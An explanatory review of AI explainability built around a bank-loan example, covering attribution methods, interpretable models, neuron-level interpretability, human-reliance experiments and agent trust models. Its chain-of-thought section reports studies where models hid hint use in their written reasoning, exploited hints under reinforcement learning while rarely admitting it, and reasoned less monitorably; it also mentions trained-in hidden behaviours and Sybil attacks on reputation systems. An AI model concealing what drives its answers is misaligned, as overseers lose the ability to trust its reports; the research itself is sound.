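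Some disagreement is harmless, because the methods compute different things. LIME describes the model near one applicant, while SHAP compares her with a population. But a refused applicant usually gets one list of reasons, so somebody has to choose the method that produces it. Krishna and colleagues asked a second group how they would choose between conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of the answers, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. International guidance such as ISO/IEC TS 6254 leaves the choice to the organisation. A developer who wants to hide discrimination can also build a model whose attributions do not reveal it.

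### What attributions cannot tell an applicant

An applicant may care less about how a method divides the credit among the inputs than about whether paying off some of her debt would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that SHAP cannot be used to answer this reliably, and neither can any other method with two common properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Linearity means that if the inputs affect the output separately, each gets the share it would get alone.

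For example, suppose two models use only debt, and both predict a risk of 0.50 for the applicant when the average is 0.30. Completeness requires both explanations to give debt a share of 0.20. In the first model, predicted risk rises steadily with debt. In the second, it peaks just below her level of debt and then falls, perhaps because lenders had already checked people with larger debts more carefully. Paying off a little debt would lower her predicted risk in the first model and raise it in the second, but the explanations are identical.

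Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any rule that uses an attribution to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. No such rule can guarantee a better combination of correct detections and false alarms than random guessing across all the models that a reasonably flexible machine learning method could produce. The same holds for deciding whether a model is sensitive to an input at all, so a share of zero does not prove that the bank's model ignores postcode.

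The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions may work better on a bank's actual model. For linear models, attributions are enough to answer the question. But the researchers also trained neural networks on real datasets, ten per dataset, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as badly as guessing.

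They recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model many times. The bank could rerun its model with the applicant's debt at 20 different levels and tell her at which level, if any, the flag would disappear. This is easy to do and does not depend on an attribution method, but changing debt alone may produce an unrealistic application. Rudin adds that the smallest helpful change may differ from one person to another. For example, one applicant might easily reduce her debt by $1,000, while another might be unable to.

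### The case for readable models

Rudin argues that when decisions seriously affect people's lives, developers should use interpretable models instead of adding explanations to black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

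Imperfect explanations can still be useful, because LIME exposed the problem with the religion classifier without describing it completely. Finding a suspicious pattern for a developer to investigate is less demanding than giving an applicant the true reason for a refusal, so Rudin's objection applies much more strongly to explanations given to applicants.

Her argument also depends on whether readable models are less accurate. She says it is a myth that they must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent in performance on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of method did. In Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex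 and earlier offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The short model's faults are also easy for anybody to see and object to. For example, one rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20 in the data.

Rudin proposes two laws. The stronger one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes uses if a readable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives too. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), restates the stronger proposal to require organisations to prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. It predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make high-stakes decisions.

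Defenders of complex models reply that accuracy sometimes does require them. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, which is why people want to explain them. Even one extra percentage point of accuracy would mean 20 more correct classifications among the bank's 2,000 applicants. Rudin accepts that readable models also take more work, because specialists have to decide what "readable" means in their field and then solve harder computing problems.

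For a credit model with a few dozen meaningful inputs, Rudin has the better argument. Banks have used scorecards for decades, so it is reasonable to expect a bank to show that a black box performs better than a scorecard. The weaker law would require little more than that. But her evidence comes mainly from structured data. Nobody has a readable model that can summarise a contract or write software as well as a large language model, so the options for those tasks are an imperfect explanation or none.

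### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, even though they look like the explanation that other methods try to reconstruct. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several signs of unfaithful reasoning. For example, a model may answer yes to two questions when both answers can't be true, and write a different justification each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

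Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of faithfulness. In another part of the experiment, reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints much more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

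Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints included a user's suggested answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and information the model was not supposed to have. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

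How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a user's suggestion in 53.9 per cent of cases, but a hint that relied on their tendency to stay consistent in only 35.5 per cent. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

These rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so scoring may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's lower figures. The test also covers only influences that the researchers added. A model that mentions every hint could still leave out something else that affected its answer.

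If the bank uses a language model to read whole application files, and one contains a branch manager's note suggesting refusal, the model might recommend refusal because of the note but mention only debt in its explanation. The applicant could also learn less than the bank if only the bank sees the model's private reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged such hints in about 87.5 per cent of their private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers.

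Young cites researchers who argue that a chain of thought can help people catch dangerous behaviour even if it leaves out part of the computation. An officer who reads that a model relied on an applicant's religion has learned something important, but if the reasoning doesn't mention religion, the model may still have relied on it. This safeguard may also be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

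### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to study the model's computation directly. A language model processes text in many layers, each with thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron's activity depends on the text and affects what later layers compute. If researchers knew what each neuron contributed, they could in principle trace how the model produced an answer without relying on the model's own explanation.

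For years, most interpretability researchers thought single neurons were too hard to interpret to be useful for tracing a model's computation. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that tracing a computation required no more neurons than sparse autoencoder units.

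In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article (2026). Almost none of the neurons in the old image model's last layer made sense on their own, but 99 to 100 per cent did in a model with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

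Goodfire followed it in November with a technical paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In one open language model, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons selected in each layer for each piece of text. They left a shared group of neurons unchanged. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. This makes a full explanation seem more manageable, because most neurons hardly matter at any one moment.

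Anthropic published similar findings on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model became active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible. The two topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron added the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the sampled cases. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so facts were still spread out, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

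This work already has some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. They also studied methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Testing only the model's answers could have missed this. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

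Whether researchers are close to understanding a whole model is much less clear. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the workings of the best models. The task also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats Goodfire's measurement on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions nearly unchanged fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

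Most of the published results also come from open models, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques apply to companies' unpublished designs. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, but Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved towards more immediate work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

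A bank that rents a language model over the internet normally cannot see the model's neurons. Even with access, fully explaining one refused application would mean tracing thousands of neurons through every layer and every word of the file, and the explanation would still cover only the model. Other software chooses which documents the model receives, the bank sets the cut-off for flags, and an officer makes the decision. If that software put another customer's missed payments in the applicant's file, a perfect explanation of the neurons would show that the model had processed the file correctly, but not that the file was wrong.

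## Whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly

Developers often justify explanations by saying that they help people decide when to rely on a model. The argument has four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to what produced the output.
2. The user understands it.
3. Understanding it lets the user tell right outputs from wrong ones.
4. The user acts on that judgement.

Premise 1 often fails, both for attribution methods such as SHAP and for the reasoning that language models write out. Even a faithful explanation would help only if the other three premises held. Those three are claims about people, so researchers can test them by experiment.

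### Four cases

Relying on the model is appropriate when it is right. For each applicant, the model can be right or wrong and the bank's officer can accept or reject its output, which gives four cases.

| | Officer accepts the output | Officer rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

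Suppose the bank tests its officers on 100 past loans whose outcomes it knows. The model is right about 70 of them and wrong about 30.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 70) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| With explanations | 60 | 25 | 65 |

With explanations, the officers accept 85 outputs instead of 65, but their decisions get no better because they accept ten more correct outputs and ten more incorrect ones.

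People can make more correct decisions without relying on the AI correctly. Officers who accepted all the model's advice would get 70 right, five more than before, but would catch none of its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that throughout the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations had raised people's accuracy, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 51.1 per cent accurate on their own and 74.6 per cent accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0 per cent accurate.

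*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against judging reliance by outcomes. Two identical loan applications may get the same prediction, and one borrower may then repay while the other defaults. Accepting the model's advice would count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no loan officer could have told them apart. The paper proposes judging instead whether the officer relies on the model when she can expect it to do better than she would. The objection is a good reason not to blame an officer for one bad loan, but it matters less in an experiment comparing people with and without explanations, because luck affects both groups alike.

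### Do people understand the explanation?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict its output. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Some saw a two-feature formula that added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. Others saw a formula with eight features, and a third group saw a model's predictions but no formula. The models gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

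People who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the long one were worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. Premise 2 therefore held for a model with two features but not for one with eight, and a credit model may have dozens of features.

People can feel that they understand a language model when they don't. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

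Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked participants whether an explanation had helped them understand how an AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5 per cent of the model's own reasoning traces and 83.0 per cent of the arguments that a different model had written afterwards to defend the answer, even though those arguments could not have described how the first model worked.

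### Can people spot the model's mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each extra bathroom. People who saw a formula could have noticed this, but they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. On ordinary apartments, the short formula did not make people follow the model more closely, although doing so would have improved most people's estimates. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same results.

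The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In a fourth experiment, a message told some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. At the bank, a warning that an applicant is unlike past borrowers might therefore help an officer more than a list of the model's weights would.

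In a larger test of explanations for single outputs, Bansal and colleagues asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people and paid a bonus for good results, so that participants could not earn the most by blindly following the AI. Some participants saw the AI's answer and stated confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in the reviews or, for the logic questions, gave a short argument written by an expert.

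On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89 per cent when people saw the AI's confidence without an explanation, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlights supporting the AI's chosen answer. Explanations tended to improve decisions when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

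The wider evidence up to 2023 is similar. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference.

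People's own skill did matter. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI was 73 per cent accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People's accuracy on the reviews rose from 55 per cent alone to 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, it rose from 81 to 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, premise 3 depends on knowledge that a short explanation may not supply.

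### Trials with language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, whose explanations were highlighted words or lists of features. Language models write fluent arguments, which might be more informative or just more persuasive.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people and a set of hard factual questions. Half the AI's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

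| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, though the effect was larger for right ones. Sources helped people rely on the AI appropriately, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. The study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, so agreement with wrong answers would be lower on easier questions. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources commercial chatbots cite.

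Palod and colleagues gave 125 people eight problems each from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, again with half the AI's answers wrong. The participants had studied the subjects at school but could rarely solve the problems.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
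| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers most. However, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and the summary improved both figures slightly. The paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore too strong. With 25 people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

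Other recent results conflict. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or none. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations clearly helped people answer law school logic questions. People got 72.5 per cent right with a language model's explanations and 48.5 per cent with its answers alone, while the model got 60 per cent. With explanations, they agreed more often with the model when it was right. They also answered correctly more often when it was wrong, though still less than half the time.

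Showing people the model's probabilities did not help in that experiment, and those who saw them got 47.0 per cent right. An officer can use a confidence figure to decide which outputs to doubt, but if the model reports 80 per cent confidence for each of ten applicants and is wrong about two, she cannot tell from the figure which two.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the 2024 analysis, using AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Unlike in 2024, the gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation.

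This is the best broad evidence for explanations, but it only weakly supports premise 3. Experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. People can also do better by accepting more of a strong AI's answers, as the officers would if they accepted all 100 outputs.

### From doubt to a better decision

People may doubt an AI system's output and still rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that links each claim in a language model's answer about scientific papers to the supporting evidence. In a trial with 26 people, the tool lowered their trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. Several participants who were short of time hardly edited the model's text.

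Checking sources also takes time, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24.2 per cent if they didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful, but unopened links could hardly have helped anyone check an answer.

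Rejecting a wrong output also does little for someone who cannot find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time. Both always know when it is right and otherwise decide for themselves, so they rely on it equally well. But the person who is 80 per cent accurate alone gets $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82$ per cent of the images right, while the person who is 50 per cent accurate alone gets 55 per cent.

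A loan officer with only two options has an easier task, because if she rejects a wrong prediction of default, the only other option is correct. But she may not have time to read the file, or a policy may require her to follow the system's prediction.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their example, an AI draws a path through a maze, and the user can check in seconds that it leads to the exit, which is much quicker than solving the maze. This check works regardless of how the AI found the path. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, so premise 1 may not be necessary.

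Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not outperform both, and in the remaining three they did so equally well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations were verifiable, and the results were already published. Their theory would have more support if it had predicted new results.

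It does fit some of the later ones. In three of the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues used, the explanation contradicted itself. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83.3 per cent when it did not. Readers can also check the argument in a logic question step by step, which may be why explanations helped so much in the 2026 experiment. But Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on similar questions, so this cannot be the whole reason.

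A loan officer cannot verify a prediction of default when deciding on a loan, because the outcome is not yet known, but she can check some of the facts behind it. If the explanation lists two missed payments and links to the records, she can see whether the payments belong to another customer. This check would catch errors in the data but not a bad prediction made from correct data.

Interfaces can make such checks more or less likely:

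- **Showing evidence in place.** *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with sources when they could open the evidence beside the claim, for example from a drop-down button. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chat systems and found that many designs treated them as decoration.
- **Asking people to think first.** In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price every apartment before they saw the model. People who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes as well as the others did. Fok and Weld warn that designs of this kind take more time and effort.
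- **Showing similar cases.** *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people classified tables of data or short texts. Only explanations that gave examples improved their performance, and highlighting the important features did not. The bank could show the officer two similar past borrowers and whether they repaid.

### What success would look like

If an explanation makes officers trust the model more, the bank still has to find out whether that trust is warranted. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If officers trusted the credit model because its screen looked polished, they would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse. Their trust would therefore be unwarranted, even if the model was good.

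Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that measures people's trust, changes how trustworthy the model really is, and then measures their trust again. The bank could run it on past loans so that no applicant is harmed. Officers would first use the normal model and then, without being told, a version that makes twice as many mistakes. If they accepted 85 per cent of the outputs from the first and 84 per cent from the second, their trust would hardly depend on the model's quality. A comparison group without explanations would show whether the explanations had made officers more or less sensitive to the change.

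The bank would also have to specify what officers should trust the model to do. Jacovi and colleagues call this a contract, and different contracts need different evidence. An officer might learn from explanations that the model uses debt sensibly, but she could not tell by reviewing one file at a time whether it wrongly flags more people in group A.

Passing this test would not prove that officers rely on AI appropriately. They could correctly learn that the normal model is better and then accept all its outputs, including the wrong ones, so the bank would also need to count the four cases.

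### Finding faults and contesting a refusal

Explanations have other uses, such as helping developers find a model's faults, and changes in users' reliance are the wrong test of these. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could predict that the model would misprice their one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because its formula showed how much each bathroom added to the price. Seeing the same formula made participants worse at catching the mistake, but they had to judge one apartment after another, while the researchers had time to study the whole model. Developers should therefore judge such explanations by how many real faults they help to find and fix.

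By the time a bank refuses an applicant, it has already relied on the model, so she needs an explanation that helps her get a wrong decision changed. The EU AI Act provides for a right to an explanation of some decisions, and its value to her depends on whether she can use it for this purpose. She may be better placed than the officer to check the facts, since she knows whether she missed those two payments. But she needs the records the bank used and a person with the authority to correct them, and a ranking of the model's inputs doesn't give her either.

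The bank could test this by giving volunteers sample refusals, some containing an error, with or without an explanation. It would count how many errors the volunteers found, how many of those its staff then corrected, and how often the volunteers challenged a sound refusal. The experiments on reliance did not measure any of this. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, when the AI's answer was wrong and had no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 65.3 per cent to 27.6 per cent. If refused applicants react in the same way, a convincing explanation could stop some of them from challenging a mistake, and a fall in complaints would be poor evidence that the bank was making fewer mistakes.

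## Trust models: estimating reliability from a record of behaviour

Trust models use an agent's past outcomes to estimate how reliably it will behave, so they don't require an explanation of how it makes decisions. Researchers developed them for software agents that trade or cooperate with strangers, long before language models could do either.

### Choosing a partner that nobody can inspect

In an open system, such as an online market, agents belong to different owners and can join or leave at any time. Several may offer the same service at different speeds and levels of quality. An agent that needs the service cannot read the others' code, and any of them might gain by cheating. In *Trust in multi-agent systems*, Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) explain that designers can write rules under which agents gain nothing by cheating, or they can give each agent a way to judge its partners.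 Rules rarely cover everything. When bidders at an auction call out their bids, for example, the auctioneer cannot tamper with them, but the bidders can still hide how much they would have paid.

Suppose the bank has an AI agent that hires outside agents to check loan applicants' stated incomes. It has hired one of them, the checker, ten times. Bank staff later found that eight of the checker's reports were correct and two were wrong. The bank's agent now has to decide whether to hire the checker again.

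Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis was an early attempt to let software calculate trust as a number. In his model, an agent cooperates with a partner if its trust in the partner in that situation exceeds a threshold, which rises with the risk. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, writing from 1998 onwards, thought a number alone left out too much. They analysed trust as a set of beliefs, chiefly that the partner is able and willing to do the task, much as Mayer and colleagues had separated ability from benevolence. The distinction is useful in practice because better instructions may help a partner that lacks ability but not one that is unwilling.

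Most later models kept the numbers and tried to improve the evidence behind them. In REGRET (2001), an agent rates each aspect of a deal from −1 to 1. A seller might get −0.5 for the delivery date and 1 for the price. The agent combines its own ratings with the opinions of other agents and gives recent ratings more weight. Ramchurn and colleagues object that REGRET has no defence against witnesses who lie. FIRE (2004) added evidence from an agent's role and from references the agent itself can present. TRAVOS (2006) estimates the probability that an agent will behave well and gives less weight to witnesses whose earlier reports predicted behaviour poorly.

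### The beta reputation system

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published the beta reputation system in 2002, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as central to many of the models that followed. It assumes that an agent does each job well with some fixed but unknown probability $p$. Before any evidence comes in, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones, the likelihood of each value is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$. This is a beta distribution, and its average is the expected reliability:

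$$E(p)=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For the checker's eight good reports and two bad ones, it gives 9/12, or 0.75, slightly below the observed rate of 0.80. A record of 80 good reports and 20 bad ones would give 0.79, because the imaginary outcomes matter less as real ones accumulate. An agent with no record gets 0.50.

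An agent with 50 successes and 50 failures also gets 0.50, although the bank would know a great deal about it and nothing about the newcomer. Subjective logic, another of Jøsang's inventions, separates the two cases by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The checker's record gives a belief of 0.667, a disbelief of 0.167 and an uncertainty of 0.167. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives 0.75 again. Uncertainty is 1 for the newcomer and 0.02 for the agent with 100 mixed outcomes.

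### Evidence from witnesses

Now suppose the bank's agent has never used the checker and asks another bank's agent, which has had the same eight good reports and two bad ones. The first agent has a belief of only 0.6 in this witness. Under the standard rule, set out in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013), the first agent multiplies the witness's belief and disbelief by 0.6 and treats the rest as uncertainty.

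| | Witness's opinion of the checker | Bank's opinion after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.667 | 0.40 |
| Disbelief | 0.167 | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty | 0.167 | 0.50 |

The expected reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.65, whether the missing 0.4 comes from evidence that the witness lies or from not knowing the witness. Cerutti and colleagues think the difference should matter. They argue that if a witness is completely certain of something, the listener's opinion of the claim should match its opinion of the witness, including any disbelief. They designed alternative rules with this property and tested them against known true values. Most of the new rules did about as well as the old one when judged by expected reliability, and they usually came closer to the truth when judged by the whole opinion.

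Under the usual rule for combining opinions, a second witness with the same opinion and standing would raise the bank's belief to 0.53 and cut its uncertainty to 0.33. The rule treats the two opinions as separate evidence, so if both witnesses had only repeated what a third bank told them, the bank's agent would count one record twice.

### Fake witnesses and fresh starts

The checker's owner could exploit this by inventing witnesses. If the bank's agent accepts their reports at face value, 40 false good reports change the record from eight good and two bad to 48 good and two bad, and the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.94. A competitor could instead submit 40 false bad reports and lower the estimate from 0.75 to 0.17. Computer scientists call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack.

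Discounting unknown witnesses helps only up to a point. If the bank's agent counted each unknown report as a tenth of an outcome, forty false ones would raise the estimate to only 0.81, but an owner who can easily create forty identities could create 400. Limiting each person's influence would work better, if the bank could find out which identities belong to the same person. Some models let agents learn who lies by comparing reports with later experience. Ramchurn and colleagues note that one such model fails when there are too few witnesses to expose most of the liars.

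An agent with a bad record can also leave and return under a new name. Two good outcomes and eight bad ones give an estimate of 0.25, and a new identity resets it to 0.50. Starting newcomers at a lower figure would remove this incentive but would shut out honest ones, who need work to build a record. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, suggest that newcomers could put down larger deposits, complete demonstration tasks or start with jobs where they can do no damage. They leave the right balance to future experiments.

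### When the past goes out of date

The basic formula assumes that an agent's reliability never changes. After 100 successes in a row, an agent could fail 100 times running before its estimate fell to 0.50. To prevent this, designers multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor with each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the whole record never weighs more than about ten outcomes, so an agent with a long perfect record would drop below 0.50 after seven failures. The drawback is that the estimate never gets very precise, levelling off at 0.92 even after thousands of successes.

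Forgetting suits gradual change, but the owner of an AI agent can replace the model behind it overnight and keep the name. The checker's eight good reports would then describe software that no longer runs. The bank's agent would still rely on them until enough new outcomes arrived, and the new model might fail in ways the old one never did. A more careful bank would keep a separate record for each version and carry over only part of the old record to the new one. If it carried over a quarter of the ten outcomes, the expected reliability would be 0.67 and the uncertainty would rise to 0.44. The right fraction depends on how similar the two versions are, which the bank cannot judge from the old record, and it may not even know that the model has changed.

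Cohen and colleagues suggest feeding a system's test logs into a trust model, so that users have an estimate of its reliability on the day of release. If developers train the system only once, only tests of the finished version should count. If it goes on learning after release, its whole history could count, as long as early mistakes eventually stop lowering its rating. Under one rule they discuss, ratings stay between −1 and 1 and recover slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, an agent rated −0.9 would need about 25 good outcomes in a row to return to zero.

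### A necessary condition of trusted AI?

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues, who work on trust modelling, thought the rest of the AI field was overlooking more than two decades of research on it. The 2018 AAAI conference, one of the largest in AI, had a submission category called "Trustable and Explainable AI". Cohen and colleagues read all 50 abstracts in that category and sorted them by their authors' concerns.

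Transparency was the main concern in 23 of them, and about half of those dealt with explaining machine learning. The rest fell into three groups: fairness, dangers such as attacks or too much autonomy, and collaboration between people and machines. Only the group on dangers, which included spammers and dishonest agents, came close to the usual subject of trust modelling. The two research communities hardly knew each other, and one stated aim of the paper was to make each aware of the other.

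The paper's main claim is more tentative than its tone. It is that trust modelling "could be viewed as a kind of necessary condition" of trusted AI if users would lose trust in a system designed without it, at least where several agents are involved. The support is an analogy with simulations, in which agents that choose partners at random usually do worse than agents that use a trust model. People might likewise refuse advice from a system whose designers had never considered deception.

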